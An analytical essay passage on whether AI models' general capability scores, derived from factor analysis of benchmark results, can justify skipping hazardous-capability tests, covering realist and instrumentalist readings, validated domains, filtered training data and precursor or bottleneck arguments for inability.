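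Special training may improve reasoning too. Two of Peterson's tests, one of reasoning and one of generalisation, still correlated at 0.93 after Spearman controlled for g. Spearman thought the logical skill behind this correlation might come from training or habit. Similarly, a model trained on many worked examples of cyberattacks might become good at planning them without improving much at anything else.

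The reply also assumes that the model carries out the whole task alone. When the worry is uplift, the person using the model brings their own general ability, such as planning, and may need only the specialist knowledge they lack. A low general score is therefore more reassuring about a model acting alone than about one helping a capable person.

### The evidence the reply needs

To support the reply, researchers would have to measure how strongly whole hazardous jobs load on the general factor, since a quiz covers only part of the job. They would need results from many models, including some with low general scores and heavy specialist training, because those are the most likely exceptions. Spearman's check would help. If two hacking tests correlate more strongly than general ability can explain, models differ in a hacking skill that their general scores miss. Tests of uplift would have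 to include human users.

Comparing AI models with one another may not show how any one of them produces its answers. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a standard latent variable model explains why people differ, but not how any one person arrives at an answer. They describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which a model with only one or two factors fitted the population very well, even though individuals differed in the underlying structure of their abilities. Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that this argument clearly shows the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

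The gap matters for AI once someone trains a model further, because differences between models do not show how far one model's hazardous skill can rise while its general ability stays the same. Psychologists cannot easily change a person's intelligence to test this, but AI researchers can copy a model and train the copies differently. They could train one copy on general material and another on exploit code, then test both on general benchmarks and hacking. If hacking improved only when general ability did, the realist's reply would be much stronger.

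Such experiments require a test of the hazard, and some hazards have no adequate test. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with a questionnaire that scores people's interests to predict which careers will suit them. If one score predicts careers correctly, that is only weak evidence for the others, but if thirty do, the thirty-first deserves some confidence. Similarly, if general capability scores correctly predicted many different hazardous skills, that could justify some confidence in their predictions about an untested one. Cronbach and Meehl would still want separate evidence for each type of inference. Until a test had that evidence, they would use the test only to suggest conclusions to confirm by other means. By that standard, a developer could use low general scores to decide which models to test last, but would still have to test them.

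## Do benchmark results show that AI models have one general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, more consistently than people do across intelligence tests. The realist argument starts from the claim that one real ability causes these differences in scores. But several other explanations would also account for the pattern, and they imply different predictions about untested skills.

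### Finding a general factor

Researchers start by correlating every benchmark with every other across a set of models. Here is an invented result for four benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced these correlations. If there is only one factor, as in Spearman's theory, each correlation is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. The square of the mathematics loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for coding, 0.7 for science and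 0.6 for puzzles, and these four loadings reproduce all six correlations.

A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, or 57.5% on average. The rest is noise or specific to one benchmark.

Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their total variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In the invented table, the first component captures 67% of the total variance, more than the factor's 57.5%, because a component also captures some of the variance specific to each benchmark. The factor explains 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share. All three figures describe the same table, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

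If science and puzzles correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.42, one factor could no longer explain the whole table, and the excess correlation would suggest a second factor shared by those two benchmarks. Real tables always contain some misfit, so researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps only factors larger than those a table of random numbers of the same size would produce. Kaiser's rule, which often keeps more factors, keeps any that account for more variance than a single benchmark contributes.

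### One large dimension

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But the three were related. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as expected with so few models.

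Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Scores on any two tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. They caution that none of their tests covered spatial ability, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis instead and found that the first component captured about 80% of the variance in 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks.

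Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks across 96 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). The first component captured 79% of the variance, or as much as 9.53 benchmarks' worth. The second captured 0.91 benchmarks' worth, well below the 1.57 that random data could produce. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use did not form a separate factor.

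In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks, which seems to contradict the idea of one general ability. Their tasks were more varied, and included legal documents, summaries and dialogue. But they also kept adding factors until these explained 85% of the variance, and used a method that treats factors as uncorrelated, which makes it hard to see a general ability behind all eight.

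The scale used for the scores can change the answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* covers 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. With raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. After a transformation much like the ln(p / (1 − p)) in Epoch's formula, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. But when Zhu applied a similar transformation to different data, the first factor's share rose to 92%. The evidence for one large factor is good, but nobody has established how many smaller ones there are.

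### What remains after the first component

The smaller dimensions matter because a hazardous skill could depend on one of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for them in the data behind the ECI. The first component captured only about half the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks were unusually varied (some tested computer use or video understanding) and because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores.

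The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's priorities, which included agentic coding. Hacking is also an agentic task, so even this small component may contain information about that hazard that the general score leaves out.

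Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the component would by itself produce an average of about −0.25, because it weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must nearly cancel out. The positive correlations are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and writing code at 0.53, so each pair seems to share something beyond general ability.

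The four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI gives each model four scores, each with a range of plausible values. It needs more than one axis to place people and models on the same scale, because models' strengths are often the reverse of people's. The need to separate people from models does not by itself show that four axes are needed to distinguish models from one another.

The axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Questions about hazardous chemistry and biology help define the science axis. A model could therefore rank high on dangerous knowledge but low on carrying out long tasks, and a single average would hide the difference.

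The number four is tentative. The builders had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs produced different axes until they added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, the runs disagreed when they used three axes. They agreed on the axes when they used four, but 40% of the four-axis runs placed the human groups differently.

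A better check on generality is to write an unusual test and see whether models' scores on it correlate with their general scores. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The combined result correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which the model must complete a visual pattern of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to estimate this correlation precisely, and a true correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with the result. Still, nobody could have predicted from the standard benchmarks that results on this test would differ so much from results on the others.

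### Correlated scores without a general ability

Krakauer points to three psychological theories in which one dimension can summarise test scores even though no single capacity causes them to correlate.

In Thomson's sampling theory, tests share small elements, which for an AI model might be facts and procedures learned in training. This limits how well any general score can predict a new skill, because the skill may use elements that the benchmarks don't. Suppose the elements are independent and equally important. The benchmarks together use 600 of them, and a hazardous skill uses 400, only 200 of which the benchmarks also use. Knowing a model's standing on every benchmarked element would then explain only half the variance in the skill, so no general score could correlate with it above √0.5, or about 0.71.

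Van der Maas and colleagues proposed the mutualism model in 2006. In this model, skills start out unrelated but help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book. In a simplified version, the final level of skill i is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (the sum of the other skills' levels)

where Kᵢ is the level the skill would reach alone and m is how much the skills help one another. Take four skills whose K values are unrelated and equally variable, and let m be 0.2. Every pair of skills then correlates at 0.67, and the first component captures 75% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found the same percentage in real models, but this invented population has no general ability at all.

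If mutualism is right, a low general score is evidence about an untested skill only if that skill and the benchmarked ones improve each other. For AI models, this would happen if training on one task improved performance on another. Narrow training would then raise the general score somewhat. In the example, raising one skill's K by a point raises that skill by 1.25 points and each of the other three by 0.42. With these numbers, training a model on exploit code would also raise its mathematics and science scores, but only about a third as much as its hacking score.

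Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, divides the processes behind a test into specialised ones and general executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. In this theory, scores correlate because most tests need some of the same executive processes. Success requires both kinds of process and their chances multiply, so weak executive processes act as a bottleneck. For example, a model with a 95% chance of getting the specialised part of a task right and a 20% chance of getting the executive part right succeeds 19% of the time. Getting the specialised part right every time would raise this only to 20%.

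This theory supports the inability argument better than Spearman's does, even though it denies that general ability is real. Under the theory, specialist skill cannot make up for weak executive processes on a task that depends heavily on them. But a low general score might come from a lack of knowledge instead of weak executive processes, and then the bottleneck would not apply. There is also little evidence that AI models work this way. A version of the four-axis index in which abilities multiply did not converge, and the version that was kept lets strength on one axis make up for weakness on another.

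### Developers improve many skills at once

AI models could also show a general factor simply because the same companies pay to improve many unrelated skills at once. A developer with a larger budget can give a new model more computing power, more data and practice at more kinds of task. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the general component rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and that smaller components generally do too.

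Time has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, a model's release date explains 47% of the variance on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 72% on the graduate science benchmark GPQA Diamond. This trend alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations, which have a median of 0.73. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from a 2019 model to one from 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

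Release dates do not fully explain why benchmark scores correlate. When Krakauer removed the release-date trend, the first component still captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%. When Zhu did so, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from about 75% to 60%, though the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero. Removing the trend does not control for developers' spending, which can differ enormously between models released in the same month. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlling for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, but developers of leading commercial models mostly keep sizes secret. None of these analyses controls for the content of the training data, which may matter most for a hazardous skill.

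Epoch AI describes two worlds that would give nearly the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, but concedes that such training might generalise well.

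In the deep world, nobody could give a model a dangerous level of hacking skill without also raising its general score. In the contingent world, a low score means the developer had a small budget or spent it on other things, and someone who wanted only the hazardous skill could pay for that alone. A developer could also remove virology papers from a very capable model's training data, and the model's general score would then overstate its knowledge of viruses.

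The truth is probably between the two, since clearly only some training carries over to other tasks. Correlations between finished models can't show how much carries over to a particular hazardous skill.

### Comparing models and changing one

Factor analysis describes how AI models differ from one another, and Borsboom distinguishes such differences from causes within one individual. If every model had exactly the same reasoning ability, factor analysis would find no reasoning factor, even if every correct answer depended on reasoning. Differences in developers' budgets could also produce a large general factor, even if nothing inside any one model corresponded to it.

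A general factor is evidence that models with low general capability scores tend to be bad at hacking, but not that a particular low-scoring model would stay bad at it after further training.

The size of a loading also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a model's hacking skill is the sum of its general ability and the effect of specialist training, and these two components are uncorrelated. General ability has a variance of 1. The effect of specialist training has a variance of only 0.1, because past developers all gave their models about the same amount of it. Hacking skill then correlates with general ability at 1/√1.1, or about 0.95, and a developer might reasonably conclude that weak models don't need to be tested for hacking.

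Now suppose somebody builds a model whose general ability is two standard deviations below average, and gives it enough specialist training to add two points to its hacking skill. The general score predicts a hacking skill of −2, with a typical error of about 0.3. The model's actual skill is 0, the average for all models and more than six typical errors above the prediction. General ability contributes as much to hacking as it did before, and only the training has changed. Collecting results from more models of the old kind would have made the estimate of 0.95 more precise, but would not have shown that the prediction could fail in this way.

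If developers begin to specialise more, the general factor should weaken. Krakauer reports that on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that these figures rest on eight and four models respectively, so they are weak evidence of a decline. Zhu found 79% in July 2026, using many more models and different benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor has not weakened much, if at all.

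Even when a general factor is strong, predictions based on it can have large errors for models that had unusual training. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B did better at school mathematics than its index score suggested, and the same Epoch AI data include other examples. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an index score of 113.6, close to the 114.0 of Falcon-180B, a general-purpose model about 25 times its size and a year older. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 84% and Falcon 54%. The next larger Qwen coding model had an index score of 117.0 and scored 89% on GSM8K, while Llama 2-70B had an index score of 116.8 and scored 70%.

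The gap appears at more than one model size, so it probably reflects how the developers trained the Qwen models. The index also included GSM8K results, which should have narrowed the gap. Someone predicting Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's GSM8K score from the index, based on how the two were related in older models, would have underestimated it by about 30 percentage points. If the same mistake were made about an untested hazardous skill, there would be no test result to reveal it.

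## What may we infer if the score only summarises past results?

A lender can use a credit score to predict who will repay a loan without believing that borrowers have an underlying trait called creditworthiness. The score summarises repayment histories, and lenders have checked its predictions against many loans. A car insurer that wanted to use the same score to predict accidents would first have to compare it with accident records. An instrumentalist treats a general capability score the same way. Correlated benchmark results don't prove that AI models have one general ability, so a safety argument may have to rely on this more cautious reading.

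### A number with nothing behind it

In 1948, the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of theoretical term. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relationship among observations, as electrical resistance can be if we read it as the ratio of voltage to current. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to something that might not exist, so a claim about it could be false even if every observed relationship held. The dispute over whether psychological causes are real or "useful fictions" is much older. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* describes how the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger influenced it.

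The capability C in Epoch AI's formula could be either kind of term. If C is an intervening variable, a value of 140 means only that a model's results fit the pattern the formula gives for that value. Showing that general ability does not exist would not refute this claim.

A score that only summarises past results supports fewer inferences than one interpreted as measuring a construct. Cronbach and Meehl point out that interpreting a test in terms of a construct lets clinicians predict outcomes that no validation study has yet covered. If C is only an intervening variable, the only reason to trust it is its record of correct predictions, which covers particular benchmarks and models. An instrumentalist should therefore use the score where someone has checked its predictions and run a test everywhere else.

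### Observable but not observed

Constructive empiricism, the best-known modern alternative to scientific realism, does not impose this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. On this view, a physicist can accept atomic theory and remain agnostic about atoms. Unlike instrumentalists, van Fraassen takes a theory's claims literally, but he shares their reluctance to believe in unobservable causes.

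Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, though, including what nobody will ever observe. A model's performance on a hacking test counts as observable even before anyone runs the test. Someone who accepted Epoch's formula as empirically adequate for all such tests would therefore trust its predictions as much as a realist would. Doubting that general ability exists is not enough to limit the score to tests already run. The instrumentalist must also doubt that a pattern in past results will extend to new ones.

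The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued against van Fraassen that current evidence does not favour either the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena or the hypothesis that it fits all phenomena observed so far. A developer who skips a hazard test needs something close to the broader hypothesis. For the ECI, we know that the broader hypothesis is false, because no single index can fit the results of both people and models. It still seems sensible to accept the ECI in a qualified way, believing that it fits most of the phenomena, but the hazard in question may not be among them.

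Bradley Monton and van Fraassen replied to this kind of criticism that if science sought truth only about what people had already observed, scientists would have no reason to run new experiments. Their reply is a good defence of accepting theories in research, but it gives little support for skipping hazard tests. Van Fraassen describes acceptance as partly "a wager" that the theory can account for new phenomena, and researchers settle such wagers by running the experiment. A developer who exempts a model from hazard tests because of its general score makes a similar wager without running the test that would settle it.

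### The validated domain

In educational testing, the step from an exam to the wider world counts as a separate inference. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* explains the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between the tasks an exam could reasonably have included and the larger set of tasks people care about. A driving test samples from the manoeuvres an examiner could have requested, but the public wants to know how someone will drive at night in the rain.

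According to *Validation of educational assessments*, a good sampling strategy and consistent results can show that a score reflects performance across the test domain. Showing that it also reflects performance in real life takes other evidence, such as the authenticity of the test's setting. A general capability score could therefore be precise and still be a bad guide to laboratory work.

The validated domain of a general capability score is the tasks, score range and kinds of model for which someone has compared predictions from the score with actual results. Prediction is interpolation inside this domain and extrapolation outside it.

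A prediction can fall outside the tested domain because the task is new. Suppose researchers have confirmed that the ECI predicts results on programming, mathematics and written science exams. Using it to predict whether a model can talk a novice through growing a virus would be extrapolation, even for an ordinary model with an average score.

A prediction can also be for a model that scores outside the range of the models tested. Suppose only models between 140 and 160 have taken a hacking test, because it is expensive and evaluators care most about the strongest models. The test's difficulty is 150, but the results are compatible with any slope from 0.10 to 0.20. For a model at 145, the lowest and highest slopes predict 38% and 27%, which is a tolerable difference. For a model at 120, they predict 4.7% and 0.25%. If those were the chances of success on a single attempt, and attempts were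 independent, a user who let the model try a hundred times would have a 99% chance of at least one success in the first case and a 22% chance in the second.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tests this kind of extrapolation by fitting a predictor to the lowest 80% of scores on a set of problems and predicting the rest. An inability argument often requires the reverse test, with a predictor fitted to strong models and tested on weak ones.

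Finally, the model may be of a new kind. A model trained mainly on exploit code might have a general score of 150 and be given a hacking test that dozens of other models have already taken. If those were all general-purpose models, predicting its result is still extrapolation. The error can be large, as it was for the Qwen coding models, which did much better at mathematics than one would predict from their index scores.

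### Predicting results that researchers hid

Researchers can measure how well scores predict other results by hiding some results they already have and trying to predict them. Hiding one model's result on a benchmark is a much easier test than hiding every model's results in a whole domain, and only the harder test resembles predicting a hazard that nobody has measured.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table using a method called BenchPress. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the models were in the right order in the completed table 92% of the time.

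BenchPress estimates a model's score on a benchmark by adding an overall average, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a correction based on two factors. The benchmark adjustment comes from other models' results on that benchmark, much as Epoch's formula needs the benchmark's difficulty, D. The method can therefore fill in a missing result on an existing test, but if there is no test, there are no results from which to calculate the adjustment.

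Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from earlier models. After they revealed five of a new model's scores, the median error was 4.83 points, and after ten it was 2.57. These figures somewhat understate the error on the unrevealed scores because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error.

The errors also vary about fortyfold across models, and are larger for models with low scores and for those without a close peer in the data. Inability arguments concern models with low scores, and a model with a hidden hazardous skill might well have no close peer, so the typical error of 4.6 points probably understates the error in the cases that matter most.

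Other studies predict an entire benchmark from the remaining ones. In an early example from 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced standard benchmarks to a few components, then fitted a separate curve for each further task to be predicted. Zhu also kept the target benchmark out of the components. For four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 46% for release timing and scale. This is good evidence that a general score contains information beyond a model's release date and scale. But the predictor was still fitted to other models' results on the target, and the 11 benchmarks included the other three of the same type. Zhu did not run the "sharper test" of withholding all four at once.

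The accuracy of a prediction depends heavily on how many other models have been tested on the target benchmark. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted scores on four benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and varied how many models' results on the target were available. With one model, the average error was between 11 and 21 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. With the largest number available (64 or 128), it was between 4 and 10. A regression fitted to only one result on the target can do little more than repeat it, so most of the accuracy came from having tested many models. Prediction is also easier if the target resembles something evaluators have run. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which covers 11 tables of scores, notes that every benchmark needs a good proxy among those run, and that a benchmark unlike any other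 is hard to predict.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoided using other models' results altogether. They had an AI model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and on how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, they trained a predictor on these ratings and that model's own successes and failures. They then withheld 

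- a random tenth of the questions at a time
- whole tasks, of which there were 63
- whole benchmarks

They measured the predictor's performance with the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for random questions, 0.81 for withheld tasks and 0.75 for withheld benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the older GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

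Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks left many combinations of demands uncovered and contained few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Zhou and colleagues expect broader training data to restore most of the accuracy. Their explanation is close to the instrumentalist's, since both attribute the problem to making predictions outside the validated domain.

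Two rival predictors in the same study show that a predictor can do well inside a domain and much worse outside it. A language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on the questions' text matched the predictor based on demand ratings on random questions, at 0.84, but fell to 0.69 on withheld benchmarks. A simpler predictor based on word statistics fell from 0.81 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Comparing the three only on familiar benchmarks would have given little warning of these drops. The study also does not show how well a general score would predict results, because its best predictor used 19 separate ratings of each question.

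Of these studies, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's came closest to withholding a domain. They removed every other benchmark in the target's category and found no detectable change in error across 43 benchmarks. This is encouraging for predicting a biology result without other biology tests. But other models' results on the target stayed in the data, and error did increase when they instead removed benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target, whatever their category. For an untested hazard, an evaluator would have no results on the target and could not know which benchmarks correlated with it.

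### Is the limit too strict?

Someone could accept all this and still object that extrapolation doesn't require realism. After thirty successes, Cronbach and Meehl would be confident in a thirty-first career score without having to explain the earlier successes, just as I may trust a weather forecaster with a long, good record without knowing any meteorology.

A good record can justify extrapolation, but only if it is long and relevant. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, since a predictor that failed that often would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the next task is like a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. Hazardous skills don't fit that assumption, because developers treat them differently. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, and a malicious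 user might add it, whereas few people have a reason to do either with school mathematics.

The boundary of the domain is also a matter of judgement. Every new question differs in some way from the old ones, so an instrumentalist who drew the boundary strictly enough could never predict anything. If the domain includes programming, it is still unclear whether it includes finding a flaw in a program.

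Evaluators can make this judgement less arbitrary by estimating how reliable each prediction is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this using the amount of related data behind each prediction and how far different methods disagreed about it. For the fifth of predictions rated safest, the median error was only 1.83 points. Evaluators can therefore treat the boundary as a gradual loss of confidence and use the data to estimate roughly how fast confidence falls. But the estimate uses results on the target benchmark, so it can't be calculated for a test that doesn't exist. Evaluators could instead write sample tasks for the hazard, rate their demands as Zhou and colleagues did, and check whether existing benchmarks cover the same combinations, though this would involve much of the work of building a test.

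Realists object that successful predictions need an explanation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't true. Likewise, it would be strange if a couple of numbers predicted a model's results on more than a hundred benchmarks by accident.

Van Fraassen's answer to Putnam is that scientific theories compete, and only those that fit the observable regularities survive. Benchmarks and indices may be selected in a similar way, since people tend to keep using the ones on which better models score higher. This explains why a surviving index fits old results, but it doesn't fully explain why BenchPress could predict results it had not been given. Some regularity must connect those results to the old ones, and I think the realist is right about that much.

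The regularity could, however, come from developers with large budgets improving many skills at once rather than from a general ability. In that case, it might not extend to a skill that those developers neglect or suppress. Van Fraassen also warns that the best explanation we have may be the best of a bad lot. Even very successful theories can be false. Newton's theory of gravity accounts for the tides and most of the motion of the planets, but it fails near black holes, where nobody in Newton's time could check it.

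### Two models with equal scores

Two hypothetical models, Ash and Birch, both have a general score of 150. Their developers used the same computing power and the same training data, except that Birch's developer removed everything about dangerous pathogens. None of the benchmarks in the index covers that subject. A test of pathogen knowledge has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, estimated from ordinary models like Ash, so the formula predicts 50% for both models.

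Neither a realist nor an instrumentalist has to believe this prediction for Birch, and both would want to test the model. The realist can say that the two models reason equally well but Birch lacks specific knowledge. If the missing material is worth 20 index points on this test, Birch will score about 5%. The instrumentalist can say that nobody has checked the formula on models with filtered training data, so the general score supports no prediction.

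The realist and the instrumentalist disagree about what to expect when a user gives Birch the missing material, for example by uploading textbooks or letting it search the web. The realist expects Birch to catch up with Ash quickly, because on this view it can already understand and apply what it reads. The score gives the instrumentalist no reason to expect this. Birch might catch up, or it might need extensive training on similar problems to use the material well. The realist therefore has more reason to worry in this case, since they take a high general score to suggest that filtering offers only fragile protection.

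The positions reverse when scores are low. Suppose two other models have a general score of 120, and one of them has had extensive extra training on pathogens. The formula predicts about 1% for both. A realist who believes that low general ability limits the skill would be reassured about both models. An instrumentalist would be reassured only about the ordinary one, and only if the formula had already worked for other ordinary models with scores that low.

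These disagreements are about the results of experiments that people can run, and developers have already trained models on filtered data. If Birch caught up after reading a few textbooks, the instrumentalist could add filtered models to the validated domain without conceding that general ability exists. If it didn't, the realist could still hold that general ability exists and conclude that this skill depends on it less than expected.

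Most of the dispute is therefore about missing data. Once many models have taken a hazard test, including weak and specialised ones, realists and instrumentalists can fit the same curve and get the same prediction. Without those results, a realist still needs to know how strongly the hazard depends on general ability and how far special training can compensate, and can't work out either from philosophy. The remaining disagreement is about how much to expect before the data arrive. A realist has some reason to expect a hazardous skill to follow the general score, while an instrumentalist wants to see it happen first.

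Researchers could narrow even this gap with existing benchmark results. They could withhold every model's results in one domain, such as law or chemistry, estimate the difficulty of its tests from descriptions alone, and predict the results from general scores built on all the other domains. Repeating this for many domains would show how large the prediction errors are and how often a low-scoring model does much better than predicted. Realists and instrumentalists could both use these results as a starting point for judging an untested hazard, though they would still have to allow for developers and users who treat hazardous skills differently from law or chemistry.

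## Can a low score show that a model lacks something every attack needs?

A developer can argue that a model is harmless without assuming that hazardous skills follow general ability. If every attack of some kind requires a certain ability, and the model lacks that ability, then the model can't carry out the attack. Researchers call such an ability a precursor. The argument has two premises:

1. Hazardous skill H requires ability P.
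2. Model M lacks P.

Conclusion: M lacks H.

The argument is deductively valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. It doesn't assume a general factor, and it applies to specialised models as well as ordinary ones. The inference from a common cause gives only a probability, and specialised training can make that estimate wrong. The hard part is showing that the premises are true.

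A correlation between benchmark scores can't show that a dangerous capability requires a general one, since developers may have improved both at once. A real requirement, such as the ability to produce text, may also produce no correlation if every model meets it. Researchers have to study attacks to find out what they require.

### Finding what an attack requires

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define precursors as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which an action is impossible. They take the idea from the event trees that engineers use to analyse nuclear accidents. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to know how to open locks, which takes precision and technical knowledge. More basically, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

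We can be surer of some of these requirements than others. A thief who has stolen the combination doesn't need to pick the lock, and Pistillo and Stix say only that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without. Every thief does have to perceive the vault somehow, but almost everyone can. Similarly, the more basic an AI precursor is, the surer we can be that an attack requires it, but the less likely it is that a modern model lacks it.

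The Frontier Model Forum calls the search for missing precursors a bottleneck assessment. Domain experts study past attacks to identify the technical, knowledge or operational barriers that AI might remove. The developer then builds a test that stands in for the real ability and calibrates its difficulty against people, often experts. For example, if experts think a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, the developer tests whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory protocols. If novices still perform well below expert level with the model's help, that is evidence that the barrier remains. Developers often test a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

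A barrier that experts identify may not apply to every attack. According to the Forum, experts agree that coming up with ideas is a bottleneck in developing new biological threats. But a model that fails a test of this skill may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested, because someone who plans to use a known pathogen doesn't need a new idea.

How much laboratory skill an attack needs is also disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. If they are right, a test calibrated to expert performance sets too high a threshold, because a novice could fall well short of an expert and still have enough skill.

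In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for bottlenecks in 13 major cyberattacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. Ten security experts at Google estimated the resources a typical Google security specialist would need for each phase without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total. No phase was a bottleneck in all 13 attacks. Weaponisation, in which attackers prepare their malicious code and other tools, was a bottleneck in nine, reconnaissance in seven and exploitation in four.

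A bottleneck in this sense is a phase that takes a lot of resources, which doesn't make it necessary. An attacker may be able to avoid it by buying tools from someone else, and a phase that takes few resources can still be indispensable. A model can also greatly reduce the resources an attack needs without helping with the bottleneck. Weaponisation took about 36% of the resources on average. If a model can't help with that phase but halves the resources needed for everything else, an attack with this breakdown needs 32% fewer resources overall. That kind of help is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems can now support attackers at several steps of an attack.

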